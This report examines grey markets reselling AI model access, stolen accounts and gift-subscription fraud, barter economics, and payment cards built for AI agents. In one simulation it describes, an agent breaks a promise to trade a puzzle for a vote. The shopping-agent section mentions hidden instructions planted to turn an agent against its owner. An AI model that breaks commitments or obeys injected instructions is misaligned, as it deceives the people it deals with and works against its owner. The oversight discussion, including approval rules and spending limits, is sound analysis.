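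The market is fairly large and quite open. Matt Lenhard's investigation *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* found price-comparison sites, affiliate schemes and a directory that held a daily lottery for access keys. The ten busiest relays Lenhard tracked had a combined 3.6 million visits a month, though this doesn't measure how many customers they had. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised the investigation, says its main source was a single Chinese forum thread.

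### What does a dollar of credit cost?

One listing in Lenhard's article offered the equivalent of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which works out to about 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit.

The article renders this as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which reverses the ratio and gets the currency wrong. The price is 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. As written, the figure means that customers pay nearly eight times the official price. A reader who corrects only the ratio might conclude that a dollar of usage costs 13 cents, a discount of 87 percent.

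The official rate on 24 June 2026 was 6.8195 yuan to the dollar (Zhang 2026, *China’s central bank sets weaker yuan midpoint against US dollar*). At that rate, 425 yuan was about $62, so each dollar of credit cost 1.9 cents, a discount of about 98 percent.

That listing was unusually cheap. Qian gives a typical price of about 1 yuan per dollar of usage, a discount of 85 percent.

| Offer | Cost of $100 of official usage | Discount |
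|---|---|---|
| Bought from the provider | $100 | None |
| Stolen access, as reported by the security firm Pillar Security | $40 to $60 | 40% to 60% |
| Typical relay price in Qian's account | About $15 | 85% |
| Lowest relay prices in the same account | $5 | 95% |
| The 425-yuan listing | $1.87 | 98% |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* takes its headline from the cheap end of Qian's range.

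These discounts are much larger than the 30 percent in the Chen case, where the final buyers probably paid close to face value for an Apple card. Relay access is cheaper partly because some of it costs the supplier nothing. A flat-rate subscription can also provide far more usage than the same money would buy at the normal rate. But a relay that paid $200 for a subscription would have to get about $10,700 of usage from it to break even on the 425-yuan listing, before any other costs. Either the relay paid much less than $200 per account, or the buyers did not get what the listing promised.

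Some relays may also make money from their customers' data. Every request and answer passes through the operator's server, and records of AI models doing real programming work are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that selling these records is the real business and that cheap access is a way to attract customers. Tom's Hardware reports this resale as fact, but Qian wrote that nobody had verified whether relays were doing it systematically.

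### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, checked whether relays supplied the models they advertised. They identified 17 relays and tested three in depth, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Qian and Tom's Hardware both wrongly write that the researchers audited 17.

They tested eight models through each of the three relays, making 24 combinations. For each combination, they sent a set of questions and compared the style of the answers with that of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled a different model more closely than the one advertised. Two relays that claimed to offer GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of a small, freely available Chinese model. When the researchers tested the method on models they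 ran themselves, it raised a false alarm 3 percent of the time, so false alarms would explain at most about one of the 11 cases.

In at least four of the mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a newer or larger model than the one requested, so customers were not cheated every time. Those cases could reflect careless routing, or a supplier using whatever accounts it had.

In the audit's best-known result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 percent on a medical exam through Google's own service but only about 37 percent through each of the three relays. The fingerprints at all three relays matched Gemini-2.5-flash, so the drop may have another cause, such as different settings or a shared supplier, although news reports treat it as proof that the relays had substituted another model. The researchers could not determine the cause, but the drop is equally bad for a buyer who needs medical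 answers, whatever the reason.

Most customers could not run an audit like this. They see only text, including a model name supplied by the relay. Good models sometimes give poor answers, and the same question can produce a different answer each time, so one bad result proves little.

A cheap substitute can also perform well on most tasks. One relay sold access to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen score almost the same on a set of difficult science questions, 44.6 and 42.9 percent, but differ more in competition mathematics, where they score 14.4 and 3.3 percent. A customer who used the relay for everyday questions might never notice the difference.

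The customer also has to trust the relay's token count. An operator could inflate it deliberately or, as Qian notes, drive it up unintentionally. AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, so the customer pays full price for the same text again. Two relays with the same price per token may therefore charge very different amounts for the same job.

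Someone who buys credit directly also relies on the provider's count, but at least has a contract with a company they can sue. This problem rarely arises with a gift card, because the holder can easily tell whether a shop accepts the code for $100 of goods.

### Stolen AI access

Thieves also sell access to other people's AI systems. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about five weeks from December 2025. The researchers connected some of these attacks to a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent off. It accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so some of its customers paid through a regulated service.

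The 35,000 sessions were attacks on decoys, not actual thefts, and by late January 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed aimed more at companies' internal systems than at reselling AI. Pillar Security also sells protection against such attacks. Its evidence shows that the trade exists and gives an idea of its prices, but it doesn't show how much AI use thieves resell.

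In *LLMjacking*, an article for the security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) dates the first reports of this kind of theft to May 2024 and argues that it has since grown from isolated attacks into a commercial market. The article relies on Pillar's findings for the marketplace, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

A thief who resells access to someone else's AI account sells tokens as the model produces them, unlike a thief with a gift card code. The sales end when the account's owner notices the bill and shuts the account. The thief therefore needs a steady supply of both victims and customers, which a marketplace provides.

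### Fraudulent gift subscriptions

Gift subscriptions are easier to resell than stolen access because they come as codes. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* (2026) cites a May 2026 Guardian report that Claude customers were finding charges for gifts they had never bought. One man with a $20 monthly plan found two payments of $200 on his credit card. Another customer reported ten charges of £18, and a third had paid €216 three times. Thieves had got into the customers' accounts without breaching Anthropic's own systems, and could then resell the codes, often for cryptocurrency.

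Anthropic said it was adding protections and cancelling subscriptions when it identified a scam. Cancellation leaves the buyer of a stolen code with nothing, which is one reason to expect these codes to sell at a discount. None of the published reports gives a resale price or a total loss.

Victims can struggle to get their money back. ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026) describes a customer who lost about $315 to two unauthorised gift purchases. His bank, Chase, rejected his claim, treating a receipt from Claude as proof that he had authorised the charges. It also said the purchases came from his usual internet address.

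Anthropic had meanwhile banned his account, and he said he had contacted the company about two dozen times. It refunded him and restored his access after the television station intervened. The company blamed a compromise of his device and said it had taken further steps to protect customers' payment details. The right to dispute a charge protects cardholders less when the fraudulent purchase comes from their own account and computer.

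### Identity checks since April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, though many customers never encounter these checks. Persona, an identity verification company, carries them out, according to Okta's *free tokens for sale*. Qian describes Anthropic as the first major consumer AI company to ask for this much identification.

Anthropic already had reasons to want better checks. Two months earlier, it had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese AI companies and accused those companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It had also banned companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other places where it does not offer its services.

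Resale continued after the checks began. Qian describes a market working with the checks in place and reports that suppliers were recruiting people in poorer countries to complete them. The 425-yuan listing appeared in an article that Willison linked to in late July. If the checks had made accounts scarce, relay prices should have risen. That listing was far below the typical price Qian had found, but a single offer on a comparison site can't show whether prices were rising or falling.

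Criminals were also using paying customers' accounts. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*, reported at the start of September that Anthropic had warned of malware that let thieves get into accounts and use up the owners' allowances. Anthropic then signed users out automatically to protect them (James, 2026, *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*).

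One of these cases points directly to resale. *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* (Сизов, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report about an AI consultant in Britain who paid $200 a month for Claude. His usage rose from 45 to 55 percent of his allowance while he was not working. Anthropic told him that an outside service, apparently unauthorised, had probably used his account to handle other people's requests. It suspended the account, which he said hurt his business, and refunded £44.49 for the rest of the month.

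Identity checks could plausibly push resellers towards hijacked accounts, since the owners have already passed any checks. Lenhard expected the abuse to move elsewhere for much the same reason. But thieves were reselling AI access well before April 2026, so the September cases do not prove that the checks caused a shift. Nobody has published figures for resale volume before and after the checks, and the checks may have reduced resale without ending it.

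### What a credit is worth to an AI agent

AI credit is a poor asset for someone who wants money. Selling it usually breaks the provider's terms, and a relay's customers pay only about $15 for $100 of usage. Whoever supplied the account gets part of that $15.

An AI agent may not need to sell AI or cloud credits, because it can spend them at full value on the model use and rented servers it runs on. If an agent costs $5 a day to run, $100 in credits would keep it running for 20 days. A $100 supermarket gift card would pay for none of those days unless the agent could find someone to exchange it. Compute credits therefore matter more to agents than the other balances do, even though they work less well as money. Whether they could sustain an agent depends largely on who controls the account.

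## How far can barter replace payment?

Two neighbours can swap a laptop repair for a translation without an account, an issuer or a fee. Direct swaps get much harder to arrange with more people and more goods. Organisers of larger barter schemes have usually introduced a shared unit of account and a bookkeeper. Members then hold claims on a private ledger, much as gift card holders do.

### The double coincidence of wants

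A direct swap requires each side to have what the other wants at the same time, which economists call the double coincidence of wants. For example, a laptop repair shop owner who needs help with a Spanish manual has to find a Spanish speaker with a broken laptop.

Barter also complicates prices, because every pair of goods needs its own exchange ratio. With *n* goods there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ratios, or 4,950 for 100 goods. If everybody quotes prices in one of the goods, 99 prices are enough. A computer can easily store 4,950 ratios, so this is no longer much of an obstacle.

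Finding a barter partner is harder. Suppose 100 people each offer one service, can perform it once, and want one service picked at random from the other 99. The chance that two given people want each other's service is 1 in 99 × 99, or 1 in 9,801. The group contains 4,950 pairs, so on average it has about half a matching pair, which means about one person in the 100 would get what they wanted.

### Rings, credit and a common unit

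Trading in larger rings helps a little. If the translator wants her garden dug, the gardener wants his laptop repaired and the shop owner wants the translation, no two of them can swap, but all three can trade in a circle. In the group of 100, allowing rings of three raises the average number of satisfied people from one to two. A perfect matchmaker who could arrange rings of any length would satisfy about 12 people.

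Credit lets the two halves of a swap happen at different times. The translator can translate the manual now and accept an IOU for a repair next year, if she trusts the shop owner. She might also pass the IOU to the gardener if he trusts the shop owner too, and an IOU that everyone in town accepts is close to money.

If all 100 people accepted the same credits, about 63 could buy the service they wanted. The other 37 would find it already taken. Some of the 63 would have sold nothing, so they would need a starting balance or an overdraft. Real wants are not random, but in this example a common unit raises the number of people who get what they want from 12, under perfectly matched barter, to 63.

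In economic models, people generally need money when their wants rarely coincide, nobody can force others to keep their promises, and information about past dealings is incomplete. Software could plausibly find rings of traders in which each person wants what the next one offers, and keep records of who owes what, but it is less obvious how it would make people keep their promises.

### Trade exchanges and time banks

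A commercial trade exchange organises barter among member businesses. Don't Mess With Taxes' *Bartering?* explains that the exchange credits a member's account for each sale and debits it for each purchase. The unit is usually a "trade dollar" valued in US currency. A hotel can sell an empty room to a printer and spend the credit on a plumber, even if the plumber doesn't need a room. Members gain most when they have spare capacity, since an empty room earns nothing and costs little to fill.

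Time banks measure trades in hours, so an hour of babysitting earns an hour of anyone else's time, including a lawyer's. This avoids arguments over prices and suits neighbours who want to help each other, but a lawyer who normally charges $300 an hour has little financial reason to join.

### The Swiss WIR system

WIR, a credit network for small and medium-sized Swiss businesses, dates from 1934 and now belongs to a bank that publishes audited accounts, so its size is easier to establish than that of most barter schemes. One unit of WIR (CHW) counts as one Swiss franc. According to the Veblen Institute's *Currency pluralism and economic stability* (2011), members commit to accepting part of each payment in WIR, typically half of any payment up to 2,000 francs. A buyer can borrow the WIR portion and repay it later.

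Bank WIR's *Finanzbericht Geschäftsjahr 2025* shows that customers held CHW 352 million (about $444 million at that day's franc rate) at the end of 2025, 8.7 percent less than a year earlier. Loans and mortgages in WIR also fell, to CHW 433 million. The bank began offering business in ordinary francs about 25 years ago, and WIR now makes up only 7.4 percent of its customer deposits. But the bank's commission from clearing payments rose by 4.8 percent, so smaller balances do not necessarily mean that members are trading less.

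Members seem to use WIR mostly to supplement francs. *Complementary credit networks and macroeconomic stability* (Stodder, 2009) found that WIR use rises in recessions, when firms are short of cash, and falls when the economy recovers. A builder with idle workers and no cash, for example, would find it useful. Unlike informal barter, WIR is run by a bank that must meet Swiss capital and liquidity requirements.

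### Why credits pile up

A dentist in a trade exchange may attract many patients and then find that no member sells dental supplies or rents out surgeries. Her credits pile up, so she starts turning away members who want to pay with them. Other members then have one less service to buy, which makes their credits less useful too.

WIR's rule on part payment limits members' cash shortages. Suppose a joiner sells a cupboard for 2,000 francs after spending 900 francs on timber and wages. If he takes half the price in francs and half in WIR, he can cover those costs and still have CHW 1,000 to spend with other members. If he took the whole price in WIR, he would be 900 francs short of cash on each cupboard.

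Slow circulation is one sign of idle balances. *On Velocity in Several Complementary Currencies* (De La Rosa and Stodder, 2015) gives a velocity of 2.6 for WIR and 1.9 for RES, a similar currency. If these are annual rates, the average WIR credit sits in an account for about 140 days between purchases and the average RES credit for about 190. De La Rosa and Stodder suggest that WIR moves faster partly because its bank offers loans that combine WIR with francs. Slow circulation alone does not prove that members are unable to spend their credits, since some may be saving for a large purchase.

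After nine decades, WIR members still need help finding each other. The bank's magazine, WIRinfo (2026), promotes a yearly advertising credit of CHW 500 to help business customers increase their WIR sales.

### Barter is still taxable

A swap can avoid every regulated payment service and still produce taxable income. Under the IRS's *Topic no. 420, Bartering income*, Americans must report the fair market value of goods or services they receive through barter as income for that year. If the translation and the laptop repair are each worth $100, the shop owner and her neighbour must each report $100 of income. The IRS's *Bartering Produces Taxable Income and Reporting Requirements* explains that this applies even to people who are not in business.

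Barter exchanges must also report members' trades to the IRS on Form 1099-B, with some exceptions, and send each member a copy. The form includes the member's name and taxpayer number, so an exchange has to know who its members are even if no payments law requires it to ask. The two neighbours traded without an exchange, so they do not have to file this form, though other reporting rules can apply to them.

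Trade dollars count as US dollars for tax purposes. According to TaxSlayer Pro's *Bartering Income Form 1099-B*, the amount on the form includes credits that the exchange has added to a member's account, so the dentist is taxed on credits she has not spent. If she earns 10,000 trade dollars and pays tax at 22 percent, she owes $2,200 of income tax before deductions. She has to pay it in US dollars, which is another reason for members to refuse to be paid only in credits.

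The IRS does not treat an informal, non-commercial exchange of similar services, such as parents taking turns babysitting, as a barter exchange. A small time bank might qualify for this exception, but one that lets members trade gardening for accountancy has a weaker case because those services are not very similar. The exception covers only an exchange's reporting duties, so the services may still be taxable.

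### When does a trade credit look like a regulated product?

The IRS's treatment of trade dollars does not settle their status under payments law. A credit looks least like a payment product when only trading members can hold it, they earn it by supplying goods or services, and nobody will redeem it for cash. The exchange is then recording the value of what members supply to one another.

The argument weakens as an exchange departs from that model. If the exchange sells credits for dollars, buys them back or lets members pay outsiders, a member can use it to send money to someone else, and the money transmission rules become relevant. In the EU, there is a good case that a credit earned by fixing a boiler is not electronic money, because nobody paid the issuer for it. There is no good case for excluding a credit that was bought for €100 and is accepted by many businesses. An operator that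 also takes deposits and lends, as WIR's does, is likely to be subject to banking rules.

### Can software agents find the swaps?

Finding partners and haggling take time, but AI agents could do both cheaply. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research funding agency ARIA, argues that AI is sharply reducing the cost of finding people to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect similar savings but also foresee deliberately confusing prices and congestion. If offers are free to send, each agent can send thousands that other agents then have to read.

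Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could manage without money. Each agent started with its own good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Small groups bartered successfully, but once groups reached 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Adding a central planner or letting agents issue IOUs helped only a little. The agents could explain in conversation why money would be useful, but they never used the IOUs as money. When the researchers supplied an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted.

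The result is better evidence about the agents than about barter. If each agent held a single item, the perfect score on the exchange means that a complete set of trading rings existed. A conventional program that knew what everyone had and wanted could have found those rings almost instantly, even for thousands of agents. The planner's failure is therefore surprising, and a better model or a simple matching tool might avoid it. The exchange also had none of the friction of a real market.

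Programs much simpler than language models have settled on a form of money by themselves. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* revisits a 1990 study by Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent in which agents with no common sense learned only by trial and error. The agents usually came to accept the good that was cheapest to store, even when they did not want to consume it. They had far more rounds to learn than the language models did.

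### Agents that traded real belongings

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their possessions. Each person told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and had no further say. The agents advertised more than 500 items and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

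The agents mostly traded at dollar prices, with a budget of $100 each, though they could have bartered. One offered to include paintings and Halloween decorations in exchange for a bicycle, then settled on $65. After the trading ended, Anthropic gave each employee a gift card for $100 plus their sales minus their purchases. Someone who sold $60 of goods and bought $45 would have received $115. The 186 deals therefore needed only one payment per person, but they relied on a common unit and a company that everybody trusted to pay.

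Agents running on a stronger model got better prices. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly gave some employees a weaker model. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Across all the runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Employees rated the deals about equally fair whichever model they had. People who barter might find it even harder to notice a bad deal, because they have no dollar prices to compare.

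Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. This seems at odds with an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. Imas reports that the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), attributes some of the variation to differences in how well people can instruct an agent. Anthropic's participants were volunteers who worked at an AI company, so they may have differed less in this skill.

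One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The choice matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned. A matching system for barter would need information about both people's tastes and their possessions.

### A simulated economy with six agents

Project Deal gave its agents a market to trade in. In *AI Agent Economics*, published in August, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether agents would start trading without being told to. They built 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models for 25 simulated days. Every agent began with 38 units of "energy" and used 3 a day to keep going, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. An agent that ran out dropped out permanently.

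Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 or 34 units each, and each world offered just three a day. They could also send messages, hold elections and give energy to one another. The elected leader assigned the puzzles in half of the 12 main worlds, and the system assigned them at random in the other half.

The agents made 86 transfers in 10 of the 12 main worlds, totaling 135 units, less than 4 percent of the energy they started with or earned. Of the 34 transfers to agents that did not have enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it. Some agents returned what they had received, as if it were a loan. Worlds in which the leader controlled the puzzles became more unequal.

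The exchanges closest to barter involved votes. A candidate would promise another agent a puzzle in return for its vote. The researchers counted an exchange as completed only if the other agent voted, the candidate won and the promised assignment followed. This happened three times in the main worlds. In one case of a broken promise, the winner left its supporter out of the next assignment and later admitted it.

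Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which energy was displayed but had no effect on survival. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matched worlds where energy mattered. The agents still promised puzzles 36 times, kept 9 of those promises, and completed 5 exchanges of votes for puzzles. The researchers found only one clear breach, so many of the other promises may have lapsed because the candidate lost.

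These results show that agents can begin lending and trading favours without being told to, at least when the rules give them a reason. The researchers built in the scarcity, the daily charge and the transfer tool. Every agent also needed energy, which served as a common unit, so they never had to overcome the double coincidence of wants. Agents made no transfers in a separate world without puzzles, but a single run is weak evidence that they trade only when there is work to do.

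### After the match

In barter, one side usually has to deliver first, and the other can then walk away. The risk is greater in a ring, where each person delivers to the next. If each person delivers 95 percent of the time, a two-person swap succeeds 90 percent of the time, but a ring of 12 succeeds only 54 percent of the time. For digital goods, cryptographers have designed protocols that release each item only if all the others arrive. No protocol can do this for physical work such as digging a garden, or guarantee the quality of a digital item such as a translation.

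Quality is a problem even when the buyer can inspect the work. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which 25 AI agents hired one another for programming and data tasks. On average, the agents became 3.2 times as wealthy as agents that did all their own work, but about 42 percent of transactions ended in a dispute, and the rate did not fall over time. When the researchers cut task values to a tenth of their original level, the market collapsed because trading no longer earned enough to cover the cost of the agents' deliberations.

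In that market, a dissatisfied buyer could reduce the payment to as little as half. The shop owner can't do that if she has already repaired the laptop when she receives a bad Spanish translation. She could ask for another draft, but suing over a $100 manual would cost more than the manual. If an AI agent had done the translation, she would also need to find the person or company responsible for it.

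Repeated dealing offers some protection, because each side can refuse the next trade. The agents in Liu and colleagues' market formed two-way trading relationships far more often than expected by chance. Barter is most practical in relationships like these, where each side regularly needs what the other produces. An agent that works in exchange for computing time would need only one such partner, but it would lose all of that computing time if the partner ended the arrangement.

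## What do AI agents already use to pay?

The payment products that companies launched for AI agents in 2026 are mostly cards backed by a person's or company's money. A card that works wherever a website takes Visa is an open-loop instrument on a regulated payment network, even if the vendor calls it prepaid and makes it sound like a gift card. A bank issues the card, and somebody has to identify the customer, who is always the agent's owner rather than the agent.

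### Cards, tokens and balances

The payments company Stripe runs Link, a service that stores people's cards and bank accounts for online shopping. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a version for agents. With the owner's approval, the agent gets either a one-time card number or a "shared payment token", a credential that a seller's software can charge directly. Stripe can limit both by amount, currency and merchant, and the agent never sees the owner's real card number.

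Stripe also lets businesses issue their own cards to agents. These cards draw on a balance the business funds in advance, according to a comparison by CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company. A virtual card costs 10 cents to create, so a business can afford a new one for every purchase.

Several financial firms now offer company cards for AI agents. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate, whose business customers set spending limits, approval policies and lists of permitted merchants. Mercury gives an agent its own card, so it does not have to use an employee's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Corpay lets approved agents create virtual cards themselves.

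An agent that runs on its owner's compute credit also uses up prepaid value, without handling a card number. Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace* lets companies that have committed to spend a certain amount with Anthropic put part of it towards other firms' Claude-based tools. This arrangement resembles a closed-loop card that several merchants accept, although the companies may not have paid the money in advance.

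### Buying a $35 book

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* uses a $35 book as its example. Suppose the shop owner with the Spanish manual wants the book for herself and asks her agent to buy it. She has already connected the agent to Link, which involved giving her identification and payment details and setting up a passkey, a login she unlocks with her face or fingerprint.

The agent finds the book and sends Link a "spend request" containing the price, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of at least 100 characters. Link shows her the request, and she approves it with her face or fingerprint. Link does not accept a password because it requires proof that a human approved.

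Link then places a $35 hold on her own card and gives the agent a one-time card number, which in Stripe's example expires 12 hours after the request. The agent enters it at the checkout with a billing name and address, so the seller sees something close to an ordinary card order. If postage raises the price to $41, the agent has to ask her again. The seller has seven days to collect the money and is responsible for sending her the book and an itemised receipt.

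| Stage | Regulated company | Who has been identified |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gets her ordinary card | Her bank | The owner, by the bank |
| She connects the agent to Link | Stripe, which may ask for further proof of identity | The owner; the agent only has her permission |
| She approves $35 | Her bank, which authorises the hold | The owner, through her passkey |
| The agent gets a one-time card | The bank that issues the card | The owner |
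| The seller charges the card | The card network and the banks it connects | The owner, through the account behind the card |

She has not prepaid anything. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), Stripe may buy the book with a separate payment method and have her reimburse Stripe, in which case she does not earn her own card's rewards. The purchase also leaves many records. Stripe's *Privacy Center* lists these recipients of her data: the agent's provider, Stripe and its service providers, the seller, payment companies, issuing banks and card networks.

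If an owner gives an agent her own card number, her bank may block the agent's purchases. JPMorgan Chase does this, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Purchases with Stripe's one-time cards do go through, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, so sellers bear some of the cost of keeping the owner's number private.

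### Is the card really prepaid?

Vendors use the word "prepaid" loosely. AI Productivity's *AgentCard Gives AI Agents Prepaid Visa Cards with Built-In Spending Limits* describes cards that hold whatever the user loads onto them. Product Hunt's *Agent Card* also describes prepaid cards, but says the user links an existing card and pays only when the agent spends. Several products are called AgentCard or Agent Card, and they may not all work the same way.

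Link has a legally prepaid card, separate from the one-time card used in the book purchase. Its cardholders hold stablecoins, digital tokens redeemable for ordinary currency at face value. When a cardholder pays, Stripe or a company it appoints sells enough tokens to cover the purchase and loads the dollars onto the card. Lead Bank's *Prepaid Debit Cardholder Agreement* says federal law requires the bank to identify each person who gets a card, and that the bank may ask for a name, address, date of birth and social security number.

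Business products follow the same pattern. Lead Bank's *Issuing Bank Terms* (2025) for a commercial prepaid card are a contract between the bank and the entity that "applied and qualified". Visa requires companies that use its card-issuing software to identify their cardholders. Documentation from Agentcard, one of the vendors with that name, lists an identity check for newly issued cards but none for cards a customer already has from a bank or other issuer.

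The US prepaid rule can exempt low-value open-loop cards, but not cards that work at foreign merchants, as those for general online shopping usually do.

### Why developers like a $50 limit

An agent with an ordinary credit card could spend up to the card's full limit by mistake. A single-use card for $50 limits the loss to $50. Stripe's terms mention bugs, hallucinations and misread instructions as possible causes of mistaken spending.

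Agents can also fall for scams. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported before Black Friday that AI bots had been steering shoppers towards fake stores that scammers built with AI. Anthropic warned after Project Deal, its office market for employees' belongings, that outsiders might plant hidden instructions to make a shopping agent act against its owner's wishes.

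The limit on the amount is more dependable than the other safeguards. A merchant restriction does not help if the agent believes a fake store is real, because the card will then be locked to the scammer. The owner's approval has the same weakness, because when an agent pays through an ordinary card form, the agent supplies the seller's name and address shown on her screen. Link also treats her approval as covering only the amount, and holds her responsible if the agent buys a different product by accident.

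A one-time card number is also safer to store, because nobody can use it again if it leaks after the purchase. Software agents keep transcripts and logs, and Stripe advises developers to keep card details out of them by writing the details to a separate file.

But the $50 limit applies to each card. If an agent can create its own cards, its owner can lose up to $50 on every card the agent uses before somebody notices. One $50 card a day comes to $18,250 a year. Link therefore also sets limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days.

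### Does a spending limit loosen oversight?

People are more willing to let an agent act unsupervised when little money is at stake. Stripe's Link currently asks the user to approve every purchase, and Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill* states that its Hermes agent cannot give that approval itself. Hill writes that Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking, so the limits would partly replace human approval.

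That seems a reasonable trade for routine shopping, because an owner who has to approve forty small purchases a day will probably stop reading the requests. However, the limit only controls how much the owner can lose. An agent could rent a server for $50 and use it to do far more than $50 of damage to others.

I worry less about this on a regulated rail. The owner can see what the agent bought, and disconnecting the agent from Link cancels any unused cards, though it doesn't take back a gift card code the agent already has.

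Many businesses also seem reluctant to let agents control money more broadly. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, fewer than one in three chief financial officers would let AI reallocate budgets, though 52 percent would use it to recommend changes to cash holdings or payment timing. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company's agents need only permission to spend the company's money, not money of their own.

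### Do agents use gift cards?

Some companies offer AI agents ways to buy, spend or send gift cards. Snaplii advertises a service that lets agents pay more than 500 brands with gift cards the user has funded in advance. A person has to register, load a balance and set the agent's spending limit. Bitrefill's *eCommerce MCP Server* lets AI assistants find and buy gift cards on a user's behalf. Giftronaut's *MCP for AI agents* describes a tool for sending gift cards to people. The tool requires an interactive browser sign-in.

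A gift card has some appeal as a safety measure, because a $50 card for one bookshop limits both how much an agent can spend and where. However, anyone who finds an unredeemed code in the agent's transcript can spend it. In its instructions for buying Bitrefill's products, the blockchain network Base advises users not to let agents make purchases automatically and to show redemption codes only when necessary.

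These pages describe what the products can do, but they don't show that many agents use them. Public figures on agents' gift card purchases are hard to find.

There is even less evidence of agents being paid in gift cards or credits. In Project Deal the agents did the bargaining, but the gift cards went to the employees. The closest any agent came to earning a wage was when one employee, Mikaela, told hers that it could buy itself a present for under $5. It chose the 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. The money came from Mikaela's budget, and the agent never held a balance.

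### How much are agents buying?

Evidence on card purchases is better, but still limited. JPMorgan's move to block agents suggests that some were trying to use its customers' cards, and the Journal reports that agents have used other banks' cards, but neither gives a total. Stripe's figure of more than 200 million consumers covers everyone who uses Link, most of whom may never have connected an agent.

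Link's support page lists availability in only five countries (the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore), and some shops block automated buyers. In *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*, EMARKETER did not expect fully automated buying to account for most sales through AI platforms any time soon.

### Who answers for a mistaken purchase?

If an agent with a larger limit spends $400 on the wrong thing, US law does not clearly settle whether the user, the AI developer, the company that offered the agent or the merchant bears the loss. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, traces much of the uncertainty to Regulation E, which protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. The regulation defines these as transfers by another person "without actual authority". It is unclear whether giving an agent access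 to an account authorises whatever the agent does, especially if it ignores its instructions.

The answer could affect how much the owner loses. Under Lead Bank's prepaid agreement, a cardholder who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. If the law treated the agent's mistake the same way, she would lose at most $50 of the $400. If it counted the purchase as authorised, she could lose the full $400 unless the seller took the goods back.

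Stripe's terms treat an agent's purchases as the user's own, even when a hallucination caused them, unless Stripe was at fault. Its terms for agents that buy developer services use similar wording, as does Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*. These contracts show that the companies want users to bear the loss, but they do not settle how a court would interpret Regulation E. American Express has a product called Agent Purchase Protection, whose name suggests a different approach.

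A better record of the owner's instructions might help in a dispute. Google's Agent Payments Protocol stores a cryptographically signed copy of what the user asked for and of the final approval. Klungness and colleagues note that courts and regulators have not yet tested such records.

In *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Shaffer warns that criminals could break into a system and change an agent's objectives or payment details. The owner would then have authorised the agent but not the person directing it. Shaffer recommends strong risk management but does not say who should bear the loss.

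It is also unclear which agent platforms need a money transmission licence. Klungness and colleagues expect the answer to depend on how much control the platform has over users' money. A tool that only carries out payments the user has approved probably counts as software. A platform that pools customers' money, holds the keys to their wallets or can pause and redirect payments is more likely to need a licence, even if it added those powers to prevent fraud. A developer who adds a feature to stop payments by a deceived agent may therefore take on legal duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

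## Could an agent earn, store and spend without regulated payments?

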